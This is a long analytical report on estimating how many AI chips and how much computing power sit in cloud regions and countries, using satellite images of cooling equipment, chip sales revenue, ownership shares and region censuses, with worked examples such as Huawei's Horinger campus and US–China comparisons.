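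According to the Federation's study, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellite images could reveal much about a site's power consumption or the number or type of its chips. They were too pessimistic about power capacity, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Their doubts about chips still seem right, because the chip type comes from purchase data and the number depends on the type. A still image also doesn't show how fast the fans are turning, so the method measures how much equipment a building could run, not how heavily that equipment is being used.

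### Misread buildings

The worst error that Epoch AI reports came from misidentifying the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. The researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for the same fan area, so the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that produced a plausible 150 megawatts instead of 75 might have gone unnoticed.

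Amazon's standard buildings are a bigger problem for estimating chips in cloud regions. They have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover this design, so analysts have to rely on permits and company statements. Epoch expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power, but the existing buildings are part of one of the world's largest clouds.

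New cooling designs may also make capacity harder to estimate at other sites. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus called Galaxy, planned for up to 800 megawatts of IT power, whose cooling system has no central chillers. Whether outsiders could still estimate its capacity depends on how much of the replacement equipment is outdoors. A model fitted to conventional chiller specifications might also need new data to produce an estimate for such a site.

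In 2012 the environmental group Greenpeace "conservatively" estimated that Apple's data centre in North Carolina needed 100 megawatts, and Apple replied that it needed about 20, according to Data Center Frontier. Apple had an interest in a low number, but Greenpeace later put the site at 23 megawatts. Its first estimate was more than four times the later one. With an error of that size, a site with 16,000 H100s would be estimated to have 69,000.

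### A Chinese example: Horinger

Outside the United States, analysts often have fewer permits and must rely more on images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers, and one has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to pack more than ten times as much power into the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

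That left four buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model estimated their combined IT power at 286 megawatts. To find out which were running, the researchers looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears around the fans. Turning blades leave these smears because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. The researchers judged that three buildings were working and that the fourth would start by December 2026.

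Finished buildings can have empty racks, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, multiplies the buildings' capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, of which 170 were in use by August. The occupancy rate is for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, so Huawei's AI halls could be fuller or emptier than others in the zone.

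To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips enter use four months after sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so by this estimate the working buildings hold about 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. For comparison, they count Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5 H100e each, which is a little more than the B300 server's data sheet implies.

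The upper end of that interval is almost four times the lower end. This range is a better guide to the accuracy of satellite estimates than the near-perfect match at Omaha, because it includes uncertainty about the chips as well as the cooling. The paper also compares the result with Huawei's total sales, and Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. That makes the estimate possible, but a count half or twice as large would have passed the same test.

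Even a wide interval is enough to establish a large difference. Cottier and Bye found that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has since raised the estimate for the American site to 1,475,000 H100e, about 18 times Horinger's central figure and 10 times its upper limit. The images are much less useful for ranking Horinger within China. Two other sites there, one of them Huawei's own in Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed it, but the differences are far smaller than the margin of error.

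Horinger's 170 megawatts support 81,000 H100e, or about 48,000 per 100 megawatts. The site in the 100-megawatt example would run 69,000 H100e if its chips were H100s, or 110,000 if they were B300s. China's AI sites would therefore rank higher by power than by computing capacity.

### From a site to a region

The figure of 81,000 H100e for Horinger is an estimated installed count for one campus. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a variety of users, but nobody outside Huawei knows how many of the campus's chips cloud customers can rent. The same difficulty arises almost everywhere, because cloud regions are defined commercially and don't necessarily match the physical boundaries of buildings.

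In 2015 Greenpeace tried to estimate the power capacity of AWS's entire Northern Virginia region by finding its data centres and adding up the state permits for their backup generators. It identified 23 data centres and estimated their combined capacity at about 500 megawatts, Data Center Frontier reports. The figure was for design capacity, and some permits allowed for future expansion.

When an analyst adds up estimates for many buildings, independent errors partly cancel. If the estimate for each of nine equal buildings has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true count, the total has about the same chance of being within 12 percent. But a mistake that affects all the buildings doesn't cancel. If the analyst assumes B300s and the provider installed H100s, or misreads a cooling design that the provider uses everywhere, the regional total will be off by the same percentage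 as the estimate for a single building. Overlooking buildings always lowers the total.

Most regions also run ordinary servers for websites, databases and storage, so an estimate based on total power can overstate the number of AI chips. If all of Greenpeace's 500 megawatts were treated as IT power for H100s, the estimate for Northern Virginia in 2015 would be about 344,000, even though the H100 did not exist until years later. Horinger's North zone was easy to exclude because its buildings had so little cooling, but a building with a few AI halls among ordinary ones would be much harder to classify from outside.

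The provider may not own the building. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the largest Chinese hyperscaler leases a fifth of the country's data centre capacity. A permit may then name only the landlord, and several tenants may share one set of cooling towers. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 108,000 H100e at a campus run by the Chinese operator VNET, but describes the chips only as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An analyst could estimate that site's capacity fairly well and still assign it to the wrong company.

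A large site may also serve a single tenant. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Amazon's Project Rainier data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 690,000 H100e in March 2026, and lists Anthropic as its only user. Including the site would greatly increase a count of Amazon's installed chips but not a count of the chips other customers can rent.

These uncertainties multiply, so identical satellite images could fit very different numbers of installed and publicly available chips. Suppose a region has six buildings, each with 50 megawatts of IT power. If H100s fill all six, the region has about 206,000 of them. If H100s fill only one and the other five hold ordinary servers, it has about 34,000. If the provider has also leased that one building to a single AI developer, the region still has about 34,000 H100s, but none are available to the public.

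The method is weakest for small regions. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and says that its data may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. The São Paulo region opened more than a decade ago, and its H100s may well be in an older building among ordinary servers. If an analyst estimates such a building's IT power at 30 megawatts, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4, the true value is between 21 and 42 megawatts, a difference that could power about 14,000 H100s. The analyst could use images of the roof to rule out 200,000 H100s there, but not to tell whether there are 200 or none.

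## Estimating chips from sales and company totals

Analysts can also start with the total number of chips that manufacturers have sold. Sales figures include chips that satellite images miss, such as a few hundred H100s in an older building in São Paulo. But each figure covers all of a manufacturer's sales, so analysts have to divide it among buyers and then among places.

### From revenue to chips

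Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, but they do report revenue to investors. Dividing the revenue from a chip by its average price gives the number sold.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells, starting with the company's quarterly revenue from computing products, which excludes most networking equipment. This revenue totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, nine times as much as two years earlier. Epoch splits the revenue among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, such as its statement that Blackwell GPUs brought in "nearly 70%" of it in one quarter of 2025. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

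The price is the hardest figure to establish, because press reports put the H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, and some are unclear about whether that is for the chip alone or its share of a server's price. By one estimate, a complete eight-GPU server costs about 38 percent more than the GPUs in it. Epoch uses ranges of $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

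Outsiders got a rare chance to check such estimates in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion. He also said it had shipped 6 million Blackwells, which Epoch takes to mean 3 million GPUs because each GPU contains two pieces of silicon. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 percent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent too few.

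That is a good result, but the Hopper figure is not a fully independent test, because Epoch had adjusted its 2024 and 2025 prices partly to fit Huang's numbers. Epoch also estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean about 5 million chips at the $25,000 price implied by Huang's numbers.

Estimates for other makers are more indirect. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue. It calculates the price per chip from the production cost $c$ and the seller's profit margin $m$:

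$$p = \frac{c}{1-m}$$

When margins are high, a small error in $m$ changes the implied price a lot. Epoch estimates that an Nvidia B200 costs about $6,400 to make. A 75 percent margin implies a price of $25,600, and an 80 percent margin implies $32,000.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates for Amazon's Trainium mainly on one company disclosure, supported by analysts' estimates and evidence from large data centres. Its Huawei estimates combine outside analysts' figures. It describes the Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and the Trainium estimates as the least. Most of its 90 percent intervals have an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

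### How the errors add up

To estimate how many chips one buyer has in service, an analyst adds up its purchases over time:

$$K = \sum_s \frac{a_s R_s}{p_s} f_s$$

Here $R_s$ is the maker's revenue from the chip in quarter $s$, $p_s$ is the average price, and $a_s$ is the buyer's share. The last factor, $f_s$, is the fraction of those chips now in service, which excludes chips awaiting installation and chips the owner has retired.

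Suppose a chip maker earns $30 billion from one chip model in a year, spread evenly over the four quarters. The table estimates how many of those chips went to one cloud company, using the least and most favourable assumptions at each step.

| Step | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Price of $32,000 or $25,000 | 938,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Bought by the cloud company | Share of 18% or 24% | 169,000 | 288,000 |
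| Installed by the end of the year | Lag of two quarters or one | 84,000 | 216,000 |
| Still in service | 5% retired or none | 80,000 | 216,000 |

The price range alone makes the high estimate 28 percent larger than the low one, and by the last step the high estimate is 2.7 times as large. This ratio overstates the uncertainty, since the four assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range is a 90 percent interval, the combined interval is roughly 100,000 to 174,000. Epoch handles this with a simulation that draws random values for the uncertain quantities many times, and it reports the range of the middle 90 percent of results.

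The lag causes the most uncertainty in this example, and it is hard to estimate. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 that had fallen to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, well before the cloud company gets them.

Chip retirement hardly affects the world total, and Epoch leaves it out. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, chips more than four years old make up less than 3 percent of all the power ever sold. But retirement could matter a lot in a small region. A provider that equipped a region with V100s in 2019 and added nothing newer may have only old chips there, and could remove them all without visibly changing its company total.

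### The world total

Epoch AI released its sales database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The Nvidia data used for that total ran only to October 2025.

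Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to enter service, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take two, about 12 million were. As many as 8 million H100e could therefore have been sold but not yet running, which is more than any single company owned.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 would have grown to a little over 40 million a year later. It also reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth may slow or speed up with each generation of chips, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. Epoch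 AI's *Downloads* dates the latest update of the sales data to November 24, 2026.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI estimates each customer's share from analysts' reports. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3 percent to Meta. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000.

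Epoch checks its estimates against companies' capital spending. If Meta had stayed at 11 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI boom. Epoch found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13 percent.

These shares are still rough. Meta's January 2024 announcement implied that it would buy about 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia's estimate. Meta never confirmed whether it did, so either number could be right.

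Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world total. Its TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Regional figures from these five companies would be enough to locate most of the world's AI computing power.

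Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that the estimated ranges for different companies can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 3 and 6 million chips, 21 percent of them to Microsoft and 13 percent to Meta. Microsoft then has 630,000 to 1,260,000 and Meta has 390,000 to 780,000. The ranges overlap, but Microsoft has more chips than Meta whatever Nvidia's total is.

Epoch assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, so most of the chips that OpenAI uses count towards companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A company's total is therefore much larger than the number of chips it offers to the public. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and even that half includes running Gemini models for business customers.

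### Testing lists of sites against the total

World totals also show how much a list of individual sites leaves out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares them with a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The dataset was compiled from web searches, company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. It includes only systems that were on a single campus, used AI chips and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time.

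The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, based on public estimates of chip production and sales. It included about 10 percent of the relevant chips made in 2023 and 2024, and about 15 percent of the chips the largest companies held at the start of 2025. It covered the best-known systems better, including about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs.

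Coverage also varied widely between companies, partly because the dataset was built from announcements and some owners disclose more than others. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's AI supercomputer capacity and none of Apple's. Their dataset included few of Google's TPUs because Google rarely publicises where it installs them. They therefore chose not to compare companies.

The same problem affects estimates by location. Pilz and colleagues suggest that each country's true capacity is probably five to ten times what they found. They located 50,000 H100e in the EU, which would imply a true capacity of 250,000 to 500,000. But they also think they found government systems much more completely than company ones. If the EU has an unusually large share of government systems, as LUMI in Finland might suggest, its multiplier should be smaller. Single systems can also change a country's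 total substantially, since Colossus alone accounted for almost a quarter of the American one.

Epoch AI has tested its newer database of sites, built largely from satellite images and permits, in the same way.

| Date | Coverage of world AI computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | About 15% | 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100e, at 13 US sites |
| March 31, 2026 | 26% | 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e |
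| September 16, 2026 | 44% | 86 sites |
| December 3, 2026 | 46% | 90% interval of 30% to 79% |

Some of the increase comes from a change of method. In November 2025 Epoch AI divided by all the chips delivered by then. For March 2026 it divided only by chips sold by the end of 2025, to allow three months for installation. With the same allowance, the November figure would have been nearer 19 percent. Coverage also tends to rise over time because the database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, which hold a growing share of the world's capacity.

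Epoch AI's interval for December, 30 to 79 percent, is wide because the capacity at the known sites and the capacity running worldwide are both uncertain. Coverage of 79 percent would mean 27 H100e elsewhere for every 100 at the known sites, while coverage of 30 percent would mean 233, almost nine times as many.

According to Epoch AI, the 99 sites in the database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five with the most computing power average about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, and at that rate all 99 would have roughly 17 million H100e. This is probably a little high, because many of the smaller sites have older chips. Coverage of 46 percent would imply a world total of 37 million H100e, and the ends of the interval would imply 22 million and 57 million. The 37 million figure is close to the 40 million extrapolated from sales, but it does not independently confirm that estimate, because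 Epoch calculates coverage from its sales data.

The test can also reveal gaps for particular companies. The sites that Epoch listed as Google's added up to about 940,000 H100e on March 31, 2026. Allowing three months for installation, we can compare this with the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025, which means the list covered less than a fifth of the company's total. Meta's sites added up to about 660,000 of 2.3 million, or 29 percent. (The published table includes a row labelled as a test, which should be left out of the sum because it repeats the figures for Google's Omaha campus.) The check does not work for xAI because Epoch based its total for xAI on the company's data centres.

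The sales data cannot show whether Google's missing 4 million H100e are in older American buildings, in leased halls that Epoch hasn't linked to Google, or in cloud regions abroad.

### Dividing a company total among regions

Epoch AI says the countries where the chips are located are "outside the scope of the current phase" of its work on chip ownership. A company's headquarters don't reliably indicate where its chips are, since American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

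A company total at least sets an upper limit on the chips in its regions. The Microsoft engineers' paper put the number of H100s in every AWS region at 20,000. If Amazon bought about 8 percent of the 4 million Hoppers that Nvidia had sold by October 2025, it had some 320,000. That would be enough for 20,000 in each of 16 regions, but AWS has more than 30. The limit rules out 20,000 in every region, though any particular region could still have that many.

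Estimating the chips in each region requires a rule for dividing the company's total. Suppose a company owns 600,000 H100e and has regions in Ohio, Spain and Brazil. An outsider knows each region's IT power and how much the company has invested there over three years. The last row shows the true distribution, which only the company knows.

| | Ohio | Spain | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 600 MW | 300 MW | 100 MW |
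| Investment | $24 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| H100e if divided equally | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| H100e if divided by power | 360,000 | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| H100e if divided by investment | 480,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| True H100e | 570,000 | 28,000 | 2,000 |

The three estimates for Brazil differ by a factor of five, and even the lowest is 20 times too high. The investment rule's estimate for Ohio is only 16 percent too low, so a method can be roughly right for a company's main region and still be badly wrong for a minor one.

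Dividing a company's chips equally among its regions doesn't account for the "super units" that one of the census's experts described. Dividing them in proportion to each region's power counts ordinary servers as accelerators, which inflates the estimates for Spain and Brazil.

Investment is a better guide to chip counts when the money is for AI. Epoch estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, a $2 billion investment in Brazil would pay for about 53 megawatts of AI computing, enough for some 36,000 H100s. But the company may have spent the money on land, buildings and ordinary servers, or announced the investment years before buying any chips. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses for its retail business.

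A region census can improve all three rules by showing which regions offer no accelerators. If the company's Spanish region offered none, an analyst could leave it out, at least when estimating public cloud chips. In this example, though, all three regions offer B300s, so the census gives no reason to treat them differently.

Analysts can also estimate the largest site from satellite images and subtract it from the company total. Suppose the estimate for Ohio is 560,000 H100e. That leaves 40,000 for Spain and Brazil together, close to the true 30,000. But if the company total is uncertain by a factor of 1.25, it could be as high as 750,000, and if the Ohio estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, Ohio could have as few as 400,000. The remainder could then be anything from zero to 350,000, and the analyst would still have to divide it between Spain and Brazil.

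## What unknown quantities do to the conclusions of a region census

Since outsiders can't reliably divide a company's chips among its regions, researchers who compare countries usually count regions instead. Some findings of these censuses would hold whatever the chip counts were, but others would reverse if one country's regions were even slightly larger than another's.

### Region shares and computing shares

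The AI computing power that a country hosts in the public cloud equals its number of GPU-enabled regions times their average size:

$$C_c = R_c \times m_c$$

Here $R_c$ is the number of GPU-enabled regions in country $c$, and $m_c$ is their average computing power, for instance in H100e. Dividing by the world total gives the country's share:

$$\frac{C_c}{C} = \frac{R_c}{R} \times \frac{m_c}{m}$$

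The symbols without a subscript are the same quantities for the whole world. A country's share of regions equals its share of computing power only if its average region is as large as the world's average region. This is true of every country only if they all have the same average region size. Individual regions can still differ in size, as long as each country has a similar mix of large and small ones.

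In October 2023, China had 27 GPU-enabled regions and the United States had 22. The United States had more computing power if its average region was more than 1.23 times as large as China's. For example, if American regions averaged 5,000 H100e, Chinese regions would have needed to average about 4,070 to match the American total. By the end of 2024, the United States had 26 regions and China had 22, so China would have needed regions more than 1.18 times as large as American ones to have more computing power.

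Both break-even ratios are small. Region counts could have changed during 2024 only because providers stopped offering some old GPUs, but anyone who treated the counts as computing power would conclude that the United States overtook China that year.

### How unequal regions can be

No recent data show how a provider's regions compare in size. The best substitute is Huan Liu's 2012 count of Amazon's server racks, which tecRacer's *Amazon AWS Cloud besteht aus 454.400 Servern …* lists by region. Three of the seven regions (43 percent) were in the United States, but they had 5,701 of the 7,100 racks (80 percent). São Paulo, another of the seven, had 0.4 percent.

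The average American region had 5.4 times as many racks as the average region elsewhere, far above the ratio of 1.23. But American regions varied widely. Virginia had 71 percent of the world total, while Oregon had 41 racks, fewer than any region except São Paulo. Those two regions had opened only a few months earlier, which partly explains their small size.

These numbers can also show how often a region count would rank two countries in the wrong order. Suppose each region in the world gets one of Liu's seven rack counts at random. A country with one region then has more racks than a country with two about 24 percent of the time. A country with four regions, as Japan had in 2023, has more racks than one with five, as Singapore had, nearly 40 percent of the time. Even a country with 22 regions has more than one with 27 about a third of the time. The extra regions make little difference because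 the result depends mostly on which country gets the most regions the size of Virginia.

Liu counted racks of mostly ordinary servers at one company, so the exact percentages don't carry over to AI chips. If anything, AI chips are probably distributed less evenly. Ordinary cloud services benefit from being near their users everywhere, while the "super units" described by one of the census's experts make sense in only a few places. The sites in Epoch AI's database, which mostly leaves out small sites, range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site in December 2026 would have 16 times the capacity of the largest site in August 2024. A region that was large in one census can therefore be minor in a later one, even if it still has all its chips.

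### Counting projects and weighing them

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result changes when larger projects count for more. They collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with announced investments of $360 billion, to find out how much of the world's computing power the American government could reach through American operators (companies that run a data centre or provide cloud services from it). For each type of operator, they calculated a share of the projects and a share of the investment, with separate figures for projects that reportedly involved AI.

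| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated about twice as many projects as Chinese companies, but their projects accounted for almost ten times as much investment. Averaged over all the projects, investment comes to about $1.2 billion for each American-operated project and about $300 million for each project operated by others, a ratio of 4.2.

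Investment is an imperfect proxy for computing power. Richardson and colleagues assume the two are proportional, but they point out that large buyers may get discounts and that wages and shipping costs differ between countries. A dollar spent in 2024 also bought more computing than a dollar spent in 2020, and much of the money went into buildings or ordinary servers. Even so, American-operated projects would have to cost 4.2 times as much per unit of computing as the others to cancel the gap, and differences in wages and shipping are unlikely to be that large.

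Missing figures are a more serious weakness, because many projects had no published investment value. If American companies announce their spending more often than others do, part of the gap comes from that difference in publicity. Some projects also had no known operator. American companies had 75 percent of the investment for which the operator was known, but their true share could be from 48 to 84 percent, depending on who runs the rest.

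The researchers' search method may also have affected the share by number. They asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", a question likely to turn up government-backed projects more readily than ordinary commercial data centres. They also caution that their data on China are incomplete and that one entry can be a single building or a whole campus.

By combining their result with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, Richardson and colleagues calculate that American law could reach about 76 percent of it:

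$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

With the 56 percent share for AI projects, the result is 80 percent. Synergy's figure covers hyperscale data centre capacity in general, so the calculation mixes ordinary computing with AI. The paper calls it an initial estimate.

The jump from 18 to 48 percent can't be used to correct a region census, because the two studies count different things. At the end of 2024, American companies ran 63 of the 106 AI regions outside the United States, or 59 percent. That is close to their 56 percent share of AI investment and far from their 27 percent share of AI projects, probably because the census covers only nine established cloud providers and so leaves out most of the small projects that lower the American share by number. A census can therefore be roughly right about one share and badly wrong about another, and the region counts alone don't show which.

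### Region counts beside national estimates

Newer estimates of where AI chips are can be used to test the region counts for the two largest countries. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so trade records largely show where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that the American share of AI computing power since 2022 is 72 percent and China's is about 10 percent, including chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent for chips acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

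The table compares these estimates with the two censuses and with the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues found.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with at least one of five Nvidia GPUs | October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
| Regions with AI chips | End of 2024 | 20% | 17% |
| 16-bit performance of known AI supercomputers | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | 10% |

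If public cloud computing were distributed among countries the same way as all AI computing, the average American region at the end of 2024 would have had about six times as much computing power as the average Chinese one, and more than ten times as much as the average region outside the United States. The 84 regions outside the two countries made up 64 percent of the regions counted, but would have had only 18 percent of the computing power.

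These ratios are only illustrative, because the national estimates include private clusters, and many of the largest private clusters are in the United States. But even if every AI chip in China were in the public cloud, the United States would still have more public cloud AI computing as long as at least 14 percent of its own AI computing was there. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. The United States therefore seems to have more public cloud AI computing than China, although the 2023 region count suggested the opposite.

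Customs data also contain errors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

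Smuggling could change China's total considerably, but not enough to threaten the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 1.3 million H100e from other sources. Even at the top of the smuggling range, China would have about 3 million H100e. The United States had around 15 million at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of the world's capacity.

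National shares also depend on whether the analyst counts chips or computing power. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Even if providers published the number of chips in each region, the figures would overstate China's share of computing power by a wide margin unless they also included chip types.

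Number format affects the supercomputer estimates in a similar way. Pilz and colleagues found 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of 7.7, but the ratio for 16-bit operations is only 4.8. The table's 15 percent is China's share of 16-bit operations, and its share of H100e would be nearer 10 percent. The H100e unit favours countries with newer chips because those chips can work faster by using 8-bit numbers.

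The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres. Counting data centres puts the United States far ahead, while counting regions makes the two countries look almost equal, because a region can be a few halls or dozens of buildings. None of these counts measures computing power, and the region count is the furthest from doing so.

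### What "suitable for training" means

The 2024 census found that 24 countries had infrastructure for training AI. This finding depends on quantities in a less obvious way than a ranking does, because a list of chip types shows only that training hardware is present. How many chips a developer needs depends on the model:

$$N = \frac{T}{P \times u \times t}$$

$T$ is the total number of operations in the training run, $P$ is the peak speed of one chip, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and $t$ is the duration in seconds. A useful test case is a run of $10^{25}$ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. With 40 percent utilisation, 100 days and the A100's 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the calculation is

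$$N = \frac{10^{25}}{3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 9{,}300$$

The H100 is about three times as fast, so 2,900 H100s would be enough. The table gives results for larger and smaller runs and for the V100, which reaches about 125 trillion operations per second.

| Operations in the run | V100s | A100s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | 230 | 93 | 29 |
| $10^{24}$ | 2,300 | 930 | 290 |
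| $10^{25}$ | 23,000 | 9,300 | 2,900 |
| $10^{26}$ | 230,000 | 93,000 | 29,000 |

The largest training runs now take on the order of $10^{26}$ operations, though developers rarely publish the figures. xAI's Colossus, the largest system in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, has 200,000 chips and could finish such a run in about 15 days at 40 percent utilisation. A census would count both a region with 200 H100s and a region with a single server of eight A100s as suitable for training. The first would need 40 years for the same run. A run of $10^{25}$ operations would take the first region four years and the second more than 300.

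Small regions can still be useful for training smaller models. Four eight-GPU H100 servers could complete a run of $10^{23}$ operations in about 90 days, and adapting a finished model often takes far less computing. A start-up or university can train a model of that size in almost any region with H100s, provided the chips are available and share a fast network. The label is therefore accurate for small models, but it is weak evidence of whether a government could inspect or block the training of the largest ones within its borders.

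The table also casts doubt on the boundary between the Compute North and the Compute South. A region with 23,000 V100s can do as much arithmetic as one with 9,300 A100s, and far more than one with 50 A100s. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, using about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Around 700 V100s could do that in 100 days. V100s use more electricity for the same work and have less memory, so few developers would choose them for a large new model. But for a model like GPT-3, a region in the Compute South with many chips could be more useful than one in the Compute North with few.

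Developers can also split a run between sites. Pilz and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several supercomputers. The size of any one region therefore limits a run less strictly, but a small region still contributes very little. Adding 200 H100s to a run that uses 29,000 would shorten it by less than 1 percent, and coordinating the extra site could take more time than it saved.

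Some regions outside the United States probably have enough chips for a large training run. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed an expert who thought that European organisations needed to train "GPT-4 level models" on data that could not leave Europe, and who expected hyperscalers to meet this demand. But the census can't show whether hyperscalers did so, or in which European regions.

### Which findings need quantities

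The table sorts the main findings of the two censuses by how far they depend on the missing numbers.

| Finding | Needs quantities? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries have no AI chips in the major public clouds | No | Holds for the providers and chip types covered |
| The newest chip type that customers can rent in each country | No | Holds, though one server is enough |
| The United States leads in advanced chips | Only for the size of the lead | Holds, and the lead is probably larger than the count suggests |
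| China had more AI regions than the United States in 2023 | Yes, if read as computing power | Almost certainly reverses |
| The order of countries such as Singapore, Japan and South Korea | Yes | Unknown |
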